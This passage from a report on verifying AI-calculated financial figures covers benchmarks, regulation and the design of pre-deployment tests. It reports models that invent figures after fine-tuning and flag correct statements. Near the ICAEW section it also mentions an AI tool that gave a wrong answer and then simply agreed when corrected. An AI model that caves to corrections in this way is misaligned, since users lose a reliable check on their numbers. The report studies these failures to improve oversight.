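A second method can work backward from the answer. Adding the growth to 2024 revenue should give 2025 revenue:

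```
1,500 × (1 + 0.0909) = 1,636    (2025 revenue is 1,650)
1,500 × (1 + 0.1000) = 1,650
```

Growing $1,500 million by 9.1% gives a result $14 million short of $1,650 million, so the 9.1% answer fails the check. But the second method has to be independent of the first. If the model that made the mistake also writes the check, it may again measure growth against the later year, multiply 1,650 by (1 − 0.0909), get 1,500 and confirm the wrong answer. A fixed calculation engine avoids this.

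Both calculations also need the same inputs. The managers' "$1.5 billion" might be rounded from $1,512 million in the income statement. In that case growth was 9.1%, and a mismatch with the first answer would not show whether the formula was right.

### How much fixed rules catch

Panda tested fixed rules on financial statements with deliberate errors. The test, FinVerBench, uses the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies, reconstructed from XBRL data. Panda's software altered one figure at a time, mostly by 0.5% to 20%, to produce 1,942 sets of statements with an error.

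A program with 15 rules caught 52.8% of the errors. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a net income figure that differed between the income statement and the cash flow statement. It caught only 31.0% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14.2% of the inconsistencies between years. The program couldn't have raised false alarms, because Panda had picked rules that the unaltered data satisfied by construction.

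At the tightest setting, the size of an error made little difference, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure. When Panda allowed discrepancies of up to 5%, the detection rate fell to 21.5%.

Adding 15 more rules raised detection to 100%, but the program then flagged every correct set of statements too. The extracted data left out many lines, so some of the new rules were false for real companies. One rule required capital expenditure to equal all the cash spent on investing, which fails for any company that also buys other businesses.

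Checking an identity also doesn't verify the numbers if the software used that identity to fill in a missing one. Some companies don't tag total liabilities, so Panda calculated them by subtracting equity from assets. If a tool does the same with the wrong equity figure, the balance sheet will still balance.

### Whether language models can find the errors

Panda also gave 14 language models a checklist of accounting relationships and asked them to review 105 sets of statements, 62 with an error and 43 without.

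| Checker | Errors caught | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row flagged everything, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show that they can tell wrong numbers from correct ones. The missing lines seem to be the cause again. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified statement didn't list. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 added correctly but misinterpreted the result in this way.

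The checklist encouraged the mistake by presenting these sums as if the listed items were complete. Panda wrote a version that warns about missing items but didn't compare the models on it. The newer models might do far better with complete statements and that warning.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also misleading because the altered figures could stand out by their decimals. For example, changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79.0% of the errors and still raised no false alarms. The test included only 43 correct statements, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

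A false-alarm rate of that size matters because most answers are right. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A checker that catches 79% of errors and flags 8.2% of correct answers would raise about 40 real alarms and 78 false ones. At Gemma's rates, it would raise 25 real alarms and about 199 false ones. A reviewer who reads eight false alarms for every real one may stop reading them carefully.

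*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents that are mostly prose, such as research reports, prospectuses and contracts. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 Chinese documents with 4,123 errors. GPT-4o wrote and screened the errors, and five experts checked the results. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

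GPT-4o did best, finding 67.1% of the errors, but only 37.8% of its flags were right. Its results varied widely by type of error.

| Type of error | Errors GPT-4o found | GPT-4o's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 90.0% | 73.9% |
| Figures that contradict each other | 60.0% | 9.5% |
| Wrong calculation | 22.2% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o wrote and screened the errors itself, which gave it an advantage and makes the result in the last row look even worse. But that result may be based on very few cases. To two decimal places the share is 22.22%, which matches 2 out of 9 but no whole number out of the roughly 167 calculation errors given to other models. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, found 12.6% of those errors.

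In one calculation error, a document gave annual demand for hip implants as 285,995, made up of 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. The last number should be 10,428. A program that adds the three parts finds the mismatch immediately, so a language model is more useful for identifying which numbers should add up than for checking whether they do.

FinED-Bench, by He and colleagues, excludes balance sheets and income statements, so it complements FinVerBench but can't confirm its results. On an English set of only 56 documents, GPT-5 found half of the errors, and 57.3% of its flags were correct. Neither test includes the strongest models now available.

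FinAuditing, a 2025 benchmark, also uses XBRL filings. According to Panda, it tests whether models can match accounting concepts, identify relationships between them and do the related mathematics. Panda reports that accuracy fell by 60% to 90% when the task involved several documents with a nested structure, but Panda's account of FAITH's results was wrong, so this figure may also be unreliable. FinAuditing doesn't insert errors of known size, so the drop isn't a detection rate and isn't comparable with the figures above.

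### Tracing numbers and leaving them out

Tracing works best on invented figures. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied how easily software can detect them. They gave Mistral-7B further training, or fine-tuning, on examples of financial writing, then trained that version on finance questions and calculations as well. Each version summarized 240 short financial texts, 80 from real 10-Ks.

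The study sorts unsupported claims into three levels. Software can find overt claims by looking for currency amounts. To find covert-explicit claims, it has to extract every number and compare it with the source. Covert-implicit claims may contain no amount, so the software has to interpret their meaning. The table shows the share of summaries that an automatic detector flagged at each level.

| Level | Example | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculations |
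|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | "1011 million" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8%.) After fine-tuning, the most common fabrications were therefore the easiest to detect. The models had apparently memorized certain figures. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the last version's summaries, whatever the source said. One source said Nvidia's data center revenue had grown by 142% but gave no dollar amounts. Its summary reported company revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 11%.

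The detector made mistakes too. It flagged currency amounts in 35% of the original model's summaries of 10-K excerpts that contained such figures, although Li and Liu found that the model had copied them correctly. They also attribute most of the original model's 17.9% to accurate paraphrases. A tracing check for company accounts has to recognize that "$1.5 billion" in a sentence and "1,500" in a table stated in millions are the same amount.

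The check also has to trace the inputs to a calculated answer, since an answer such as 10% may appear nowhere in the filing. It should record the row, heading, period and unit for each input. Otherwise a division's $480 million passes as company revenue, because the number does appear in the filing.

The same experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model more likely to invent amounts. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts. The detector found an invented currency amount in 0.8% of the original model's summaries of these texts, compared with 96.7% after training on financial writing and 90.0% after the additional training. However, a version trained only on calculations was better at arithmetic, getting 32% of 50 problems right to within 1%, while the original got none.

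These results come from one small model and at most 3,500 training examples, so they don't show that financial fine-tuning always has this effect. The training examples also never showed the model when to leave a number out. Still, the results are a good reason to test a fine-tuned tool on questions it can't answer, even if its calculation scores have improved.

A tool can require a cell reference for each revenue figure before it calculates growth, rather than rely on the model to decline. This would stop a guess at 2024 revenue, but the model could still supply a reference to the wrong cell.

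### When two models agree

Running a second model and accepting only matching answers would be a strong check if the models failed independently. If each were wrong on 10% of questions, both would be wrong on 1% and both right on 81%. Even if the two wrong answers always matched, only about 1.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Now suppose the models share half of their errors. On 5% of the questions, both take the same wrong figure, perhaps because a table has a misleading label. On the other 95%, each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time, so each model's overall error rate is still 10%.

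| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| One right, one wrong | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 1.2% | 5.8% |

When the models share errors, they agree more often, but nearly five times as many of the accepted answers are wrong. A team that only counted agreements would think the pair with shared errors was better.

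Different models can make the same error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same wrong price in FAITH's shopping center example. In FinVerBench, seven models from four developers gave the same verdict on all 105 sets of statements and wrongly flagged all 43 that were correct. A majority vote of all 14 models would still have flagged at least 41 of the 43.

When two calculations of the same figure disagree, at least one is wrong or the question has more than one reasonable reading, so disagreement is useful. Agreement is more convincing when the calculations differ in more than the model used, for example when one takes revenue from XBRL tags and the other from the printed table.

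### What human reviewers catch

A person can notice problems that no rule covers, such as an answer to a slightly different question from the one asked. FinED-Bench gives a controlled measure of how many errors people find, because the researchers knew where the errors were. Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of its documents.

| Type of error | Found by students | Found by GPT-4o | Students' flags that were right | GPT-4o's flags that were right |
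|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as impossible dates | 60.6% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Financial knowledge | 44.7% | 52.4% | 85.0% | 43.2% |
| Financial reasoning, including calculations | 44.0% | 57.4% | 84.6% | 28.4% |

The students missed more errors than GPT-4o but raised far fewer false alarms. Experienced analysts would probably find more errors than the students, although they might have less time and might not expect any. The test used ordinary documents with planted errors, so it doesn't directly measure how well people review an AI tool's answers.

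If automatic checks caught half of all errors and a reviewer caught 44% of the rest, 28% of the errors would go undetected. The real share could easily be higher, because errors that pass a range check are plausible, and people also tend to miss plausible errors.

Randall reports that in Macabacus's survey of its own users, 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before sending them to a client. Among analysts and associates, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of the vice presidents, directors and managing directors who usually review that work. 27% of respondents said a full record of what the AI had changed would increase their confidence in its output. A record of a growth rate's two source cells and formula would let a reviewer spot the 9.1% error in seconds, without searching the filing again.

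### What surveys say about errors that got through

In a survey by Workiva, 84% of the 847 top executives who took part trusted AI's accuracy, although 26% said its errors had reached the board or people outside the company. Workiva published these figures in a press release, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), and several outlets reported them in August 2026. The full survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals in North America, Latin America, Europe and the Asia Pacific region. Workiva sells software for preparing and checking company reports, so it benefits if executives worry about such errors.

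Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident that AI output in an annual report would be accurate without human review (45% very confident and 39% somewhat confident). Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026) puts the total for practitioners at 76%.

According to Workiva's release, 26% of survey respondents said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) instead reports that audits caught the errors before they reached anyone. The release is the better source because the survey is Workiva's own.

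The two percentages add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the executives gave both answers. These answers can be consistent, because someone can know of one published error and still be somewhat confident in the next report. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. A month earlier, two accounting bodies, ACCA and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, reported that 93% of finance professionals had concerns about the integrity and verifiability of AI-generated insights, according to *93% of Finance Professionals Question AI Insights* (2026). Someone with those concerns could still truthfully answer "somewhat confident".

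The 26% also isn't an error rate. An executive whose company published one wrong figure among thousands counts the same as one whose company published dozens, and errors that no audit found don't count. To estimate the error rate, a company would have to recheck a random sample of its published AI-generated figures against the filings, including those nobody had questioned.

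## What regulators and professional standards require

Different rules apply when a bank uses a calculated growth rate to decide on a loan, a company publishes it in its annual report, or an auditor relies on it as evidence. Most require firms to check their tools and hold someone responsible for errors, but don't specify how often the answers must be right.

### Banks in the United States

A Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on testing banks' models from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when three banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies aimed the new guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

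The new guidance doesn't cover language models that calculate from filings, because a footnote excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, so a growth rate is outside the guidance whether a language model or a spreadsheet produces it. Under the footnote, each bank chooses suitable controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover.

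Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't binding. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

A bank could still apply the principles to a language model. They call for validation, which assesses whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are, normally before its first use. If the bank can't wait, it should warn users about the model's limits and consider restricting its use. The experts who challenge the model need enough independence to be objective and enough authority to get it changed. A new use calls for further analysis, so a bank that had tested a tool on profit margins would need to assess it again before using it to check loan covenants. The principles also apply to purchased tools, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

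The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, addressed generative AI separately on November 4. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI, introduces a framework for bank examiners. The framework sets no enforceable standards, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

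The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a tool could do, not to how advanced it is. For example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents (OCC, 2026). The distinction between initiating transactions and helping with drafts is less clear for calculations, because a wrong ratio in an internal draft can end up in a lending decision.

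According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document in advance what a tool should and shouldn't do, and name the people accountable for it. Its monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring for rare events matters for tools that handle common ratios well but occasionally get a rate of return wrong.

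More guidance may follow. In July, the consulting firm CRA wrote in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information on generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list a September proposal on managing outside suppliers, which could affect banks that buy these tools. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to reverse the agencies' approach of leaving AI agents outside their guidance.

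### Banks in the United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets more demanding expectations in its statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect on May 17, 2024. The statement applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate required capital. The PRA made only a minor clarification to it in April 2026, shown in *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026).

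SS1/23 defines a model as a method that uses statistical, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into output, in words or numbers. A language model that answers questions about filings arguably fits this definition. Financial Institutions News reports that UK regulators have written that they deliberately included factors relevant to AI. A fixed calculation engine may not count as a model, but the PRA still expects documented controls over it. If the engine is complex and materially affects decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23.

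Reviewers who didn't develop the model have to examine its inputs, calculations and outputs. The bank also has to verify that the code is accurate, controlled and auditable. Its documentation should let an outside expert understand how the model works and reproduce its results. After a material change, the bank should compare the model's outputs before and after. That could be difficult with a language model that the vendor updates without notice. If the bank bought the model, it must make sure the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, and then monitor the results as the bank uses the model.

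A senior manager is responsible for the bank's overall system of model controls, and each model's owner is responsible for its performance. Users must keep to the model's intended purpose and allow for its known limits. The board remains ultimately responsible, even for a purchased model. It must also set "thresholds for acceptable model performance and tolerance for errors", but the PRA doesn't suggest a number.

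The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a "live supervisory expectation with enforcement bite", so it isn't optional for banks, unlike the US guidance. But requiring a person to approve each answer may not satisfy supervisors. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important. A reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a number is right, because reviewers can miss many errors, as the finance students did in FinED-Bench.

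### Brokers and asset managers

FINRA told US brokerage firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Firms must supervise their business, including work they do with a vendor's tool. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests testing tools for accuracy and reliability, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording the model version and having people review the results. These are ways to meet existing duties, and they include no minimum score.

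In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and investment advisers use predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025. Advisers still owe their clients a duty of care, and they must have written compliance policies and review them every year. If a wrong ratio leads to bad advice, the adviser will probably have to show that it took reasonable care, and blaming the software vendor won't be much of a defense.

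Addleshaw Goddard's summary lists no new AI rules from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates asset managers. Existing rules apply, including those on senior managers' accountability. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that these examples reveal little about what the FCA expects of firms (Rundle, 2026).

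The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took a similar position in a May 2024 statement on investment services for retail customers. Firms that use AI must still follow the EU's ordinary rules on investment services, and their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The high-risk list doesn't include calculating ratios from company filings, preparing accounts or auditing them. But a calculation tool could become part of a high-risk system if, for example, a bank used it to judge a sole trader's personal loan application.

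### Companies preparing their accounts

US law regulates a company's controls over its financial reporting, regardless of how the company calculates its figures. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess each year whether those controls are effective. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on them. The executives who certify the report are responsible for its figures. A company that uses a language model to calculate a figure in its notes therefore needs a control that would prevent or catch a material error, and evidence that the control worked.

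A company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. No misstatement has to have occurred, so a company that publishes unchecked AI calculations could have a material weakness even if every number is right.

Materiality has no fixed percentage threshold either. In 1999, SEC staff warned companies not to rely solely on a rule of thumb that misstatements below 5% don't matter, because a smaller one can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

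In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets the Corporate Governance Code for listed companies. For financial years starting in 2026, boards should declare under the code whether their material controls, including those over reporting, were effective at the year's end. A company that doesn't make this declaration must explain why.

The FRC also commissioned research on how companies use AI in their reports. Researchers led by Lancaster University interviewed 39 people and collected 103 survey responses between February and April 2026. According to the FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting*, 39% of organizations were using generative AI in reporting and another 31% were piloting it.

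A survey in the FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026) found that 61% of the 70 organizations using or piloting generative AI used it to draft narrative sections, while 23% used it for disclosure calculations. That 23% is only about 16 organizations, and some of their calculations may have been for sustainability reports. But 40% planned to use it for calculations within a year, so such use could soon become common.

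People who prepare reports told researchers they had little tolerance for errors, because even a minor mistake in a public document can damage the company's reputation. Yet only 44% of companies had made human oversight mandatory. Senior staff also reported using AI for drafting much less often than junior staff, which the FRC thinks may mean management doesn't know how much its staff use it. If the same is true of calculations, the executives who certify the accounts may not know which numbers need an extra check.

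The results probably don't represent all companies, since 30 of the 103 respondents worked for companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK-listed companies. Smaller companies may have fewer controls and use AI less.

Professional bodies give more practical advice, though it isn't binding. In *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), the accountancy body ICAEW provides a checklist for reviewing AI-built spreadsheets, which includes checking for hidden rows, fixed numbers inside formulas, and balance sheets that balance only because of an inserted figure. Agents made several of these mistakes in FrontierFinance.

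Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute, which accredits financial modelers, recommends checking an AI's spreadsheet by hand, then checking it again. Asking the AI to check its own work isn't enough. Schnoor told ICAEW that an AI tool had sometimes given him a wrong answer about links to other files, then agreed with him when he corrected it.

### Auditors gathering evidence

An auditor can use a language model to recalculate a company's ratio or to search for figures that don't match. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. In 2024, it amended its rules on evidence to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyze electronic information. The changes apply to audits of financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025, so for most companies the 2026 audit is the first affected.

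The amendments don't approve or forbid particular tools. The auditor still has to evaluate whether the electronic information is reliable and whether the analysis achieves its purpose. If the software flags unusual items, the auditor has to work out what they mean for the audit.

The PCAOB's standards accept recalculation as a way to check mathematical accuracy. But rerunning a program that uses the wrong formula only reproduces the same wrong answer, so the auditor also has to check the formula and trace the inputs to a reliable source.

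The audit file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. A chatbot's answer of "10%" alone would be unlikely to meet this requirement, but a record that includes the source figures, the calculation program and the reviewer's conclusion might. The partner in charge is responsible for the audit, and the company is responsible for its accounts.

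UK auditors work under similar standards. In 2025, the FRC published guidance on AI in audits that added no new requirements. It also published a review of the six largest audit firms, which found that they had procedures for approving automated tools but weren't formally measuring how the tools affected audit quality.

An auditor may also not know that a company used AI to calculate a figure. In the FRC survey, only about a fifth of the organizations using or piloting generative AI discussed it with their external auditors.

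### Should firms set their own accuracy thresholds?

The main rules and guidance leave the acceptable error rate to the firm or to professional judgment.

| Rule or guidance | What it requires for an AI calculation | Who decides how much error is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks | Nothing directly, because it excludes generative AI | The bank |
| SS1/23, larger UK banks | Independent validation and continued monitoring, if the tool counts as a model | The bank's board |
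| Sarbanes-Oxley, US public companies | Effective controls over the published figure | Management and the auditor, based on what is material |
| PCAOB standards, US auditors | Enough reliable evidence for the auditor's conclusion | The auditor, based on materiality and risk |

One reason to let firms set their own minimum accuracy score is that scores depend heavily on the test. The same tool can score far lower when a test has more rare operations, so a legal minimum of 90% would mean little unless the regulator also specified the questions, the filings and the marking rules. The harm from an error also varies, since a wrong ratio may be harmless in a first draft but may not be in a loan decision.

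US regulators have signaled that definitive guidance on generative AI is impractical because the technology changes faster than rules do, according to Stanley (2026) in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. But Stanley argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

The drawback is that a firm can choose an easy test or a threshold that its preferred tool already meets. Supervisors then can't compare one firm's 95% with another's. Smaller firms may also lack the expertise to set a sensible threshold. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes a related complaint that the new US guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

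A single national accuracy threshold would also give false assurance, even if it were set at 95%. A company that used a tool that just met that threshold to calculate 200 figures for its annual report would expect about ten to be wrong before review.

These are good reasons not to impose the same percentage on every firm, but they don't justify letting a firm operate without a threshold. Regulators could require each firm to write down its error limit and its test before seeing the results, get independent approval for both, and keep the results for inspection. SS1/23 already requires much of this from the banks it covers, while SR 26-2 requires none of it for language models.

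## How to design a test before deployment

The rules mostly let firms set their own accuracy thresholds, so a firm needs its own assurance test, which shows with a stated level of confidence whether a tool is fit for a particular use. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmarking, which ranks models against each other, from evaluation, which determines whether a tool "meets tailored expectations". A leaderboard can help a firm choose which tools to try, but it can't replace the firm's own evaluation.

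Official guidance helps with parts of the work, but a firm still has to supply its own questions and error limits. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. In August, NIST published another draft with a four-stage method for organizations building their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

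Suppose a lender wants to give its credit analysts a tool that calculates growth and leverage (debt divided by yearly earnings) from borrowers' filings. The analysts ask for 10,000 such calculations a year. The costs and test results below are invented, but the statistical methods apply to any such test.

### Define the decision and the cost of an error

The lender starts by writing down how its analysts will use each answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends settling the purpose of a test, and exactly what it measures, before choosing any questions. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRiskAtlas*, did this for a Chinese-language test of financial risk review. They wrote a five-part "evaluation contract" for each kind of task before they tested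 any model. A contract for the lender's leverage questions might look like this:

| Part | Leverage check |
|---|---|
| Capability | Calculate debt divided by yearly earnings, as the loan agreement defines them |
| Information available | The borrower's latest 10-K, any later 10-Qs and the loan agreement |
| Decision | Whether the borrower is within its limit |
| Required output | The ratio, its inputs with their source cells, and the calculation program |
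| Scoring | Within 0.01 of the answer key, and on the same side of the limit |

Errors of the same size can have different consequences. A borrower with $310 million of debt and $100 million of earnings has leverage of 3.1, which breaches a limit of 3.0. If a tool overlooks a $20 million loan in the notes, it calculates 2.9, and the lender misses the breach. If the borrower's debt were $150 million, the same omission would change leverage from 1.5 to 1.3, which probably wouldn't affect any decision. Lonkar (2026) therefore grades the severity of an error by how a firm will use the figure, in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. The framework is for software that reads financial documents and hasn't been tried in practice, but its statistics also apply to calculations.

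Lonkar also gives a rule for when human review is worth its cost. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, c the cost of reviewing it, L the loss from a wrong answer and r the chance that the answer is still wrong after review. Review pays when

```
q < 1 − r − c/L
```

In practice r depends on q, because reviewers have fewer errors to miss when the tool makes fewer. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the rule becomes

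```
error rate > c / (d × L)
```

Suppose a lender's reviewers take 12 minutes to check an answer, at a cost of $20, and catch half of the errors. If a wrong leverage ratio costs the lender $2,000 on average, review saves money when more than 2% of the ratios are wrong. If a wrong growth rate costs $400, review saves money when more than 10% of the rates are wrong. The lender therefore lets analysts use answers without review only if the error rate is at most 2% for leverage ratios and 10% for growth rates.

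Average costs can hide a rare, very expensive mistake. The lender could also have a person check every ratio that the tool puts within 0.3 of a limit. This would catch the 2.9 in the example, but not a much larger error that made the borrower look safe.

### Build a coverage grid

A coverage grid divides the test by operation, number of steps, type of evidence and document layout. With four operations, three step counts, three types of evidence and three layouts, the grid already has 108 cells. Many of these never occur in the lender's work, and the lender would treat some of the others the same way. After sorting six months of its analysts' real questions, the lender settles on six cells.

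| Operation | Steps | Evidence and layout | Share of real questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year growth | 2 | One simple table | 45% | 300 |
| One-year growth, mixed units | 3 | A table and a sentence | 15% | 130 |
| Compound growth | 4 or more | Tables in several filings | 5% | 120 |
| Basic leverage | 3 | Main financial statements | 20% | 200 |
| Adjusted leverage | 4 or more | Main statements and notes | 12% | 130 |
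| Leverage against a changing limit | 4 or more | Filing and loan agreement | 3% | 120 |

If the 1,000 test questions matched the mix of real questions, only 30 would involve a changing limit. Even if the tool got all 30 right, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 9.5%. The lender therefore sets a minimum of 120 questions per cell. It then weights each cell by its share of real questions, so the extra rare questions don't distort the overall score.

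Results for each cell matter because a model that is good at one task may not be good at another. Zhong and colleagues tested 33 model configurations on eleven review tasks, from extracting information to predicting legal outcomes. The model rankings for each pair of tasks had an average correlation of 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order. Nine different configurations ranked first on at least one task.

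Financial knowledge scores were also an unreliable way to choose a model. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K3 were 0.01 points apart on financial knowledge, but Gemini led by 14.1 points at selecting the legal provisions that applied to a case, and Kimi led by 8.5 points at predicting legal outcomes. The configuration with the highest financial knowledge score was 11.2 points behind the best configuration on quantitative reasoning and 18.0 points behind the best on extracting information.

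Those losses are probably somewhat exaggerated. Zhong and colleagues ran each question only once, and the highest of 33 scores is usually partly due to luck. The tasks also differ more from one another than growth and leverage do. But the lender would see such differences only if it reported each cell separately.

### Decide how many questions are enough

If a tool fails a share p of the time, its chance of getting through n independent questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

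```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

Khatuya and colleagues reported that FINDER answered all 20 of FinQA's yes-or-no questions correctly. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. A tester needs 299 answers without a failure to show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

A test can also allow some failures if it has more questions.

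| Failures allowed | Questions needed to show under 5% | Questions needed to show under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

A good tool is more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few failures than a shorter one that allows none. A tool that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, would have only about a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a failure. With 773 questions and three failures allowed, its chance of passing would be about 46%. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,900 questions, with more failures allowed.

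These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same filing usually aren't. If the software garbles a filing's tables, several answers may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each filing supplies m questions, and r is now the correlation between results on questions from the same filing. Then n questions are worth about

```
n / (1 + (m − 1)r)     independent questions
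```

With five questions per filing and a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same filing, the divisor is 2.2, so 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 455 independent ones. To show a failure rate under 1%, the lender would need about 658 answers without an error, instead of 299. It would learn more by adding filings than by asking more questions about the same ones.

The correlation has to come from a pilot or a cautious assumption, because a test without failures can't show whether failures cluster. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a method for measuring the effect of grouping directly from the results and for planning the size of the test from a pilot. The method relies on approximations that don't work when a score is 0% or 100%, so it can't replace the zero-failure formula.

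The lender avoids most of the problem by using at most one question per company in each cell. It can then treat the questions within a cell as roughly independent, although the whole test is still equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent questions.

### Use recent filings and check the answer key

The lender should choose filings published after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorized the figures. It should also keep the questions and answers private, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, so they don't end up in training data.

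The sample should include filings with common difficulties, such as restated accounts, scanned pages, unusual financial years and a move from profit to loss. If the lender tried several versions of the tool during development, it should also set aside filings from companies that weren't used in that work. Otherwise the developers may have adjusted the tool to the quirks of the test documents.

Two people should answer each question independently, without seeing the tool's answer, and a third should settle their disagreements. Lonkar separates annotator mistakes from ambiguous evidence, unclear instructions and inconsistencies in the document. Each needs a different remedy. If one annotator copied the wrong year, the third person corrects the answer key. If the loan agreement doesn't make clear whether leases count as debt, the key should accept both ratios or require the tool to ask.

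The lender should keep each annotator's original answer as well as the agreed one. If the two annotators often disagree about adjusted leverage, a low score in that cell may be due to unclear definitions, which would also cause problems for the lender's analysts if they worked without the tool.

### Add altered versions and repeated runs

The lender takes 200 of its questions and makes four versions of each, one with the question reworded, one with the units changed, one with a value changed and one with a filing removed. To change values, software can alter one figure at a time, as in Panda's FinVerBench, and the lender's reference program can recalculate the answer.

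The lender also runs each of the 200 unchanged questions four more times. If 13 answers go from right to wrong when it rewords the questions, but 4 do when it repeats them unchanged, then rewording probably caused about 9 of the 13 changes.

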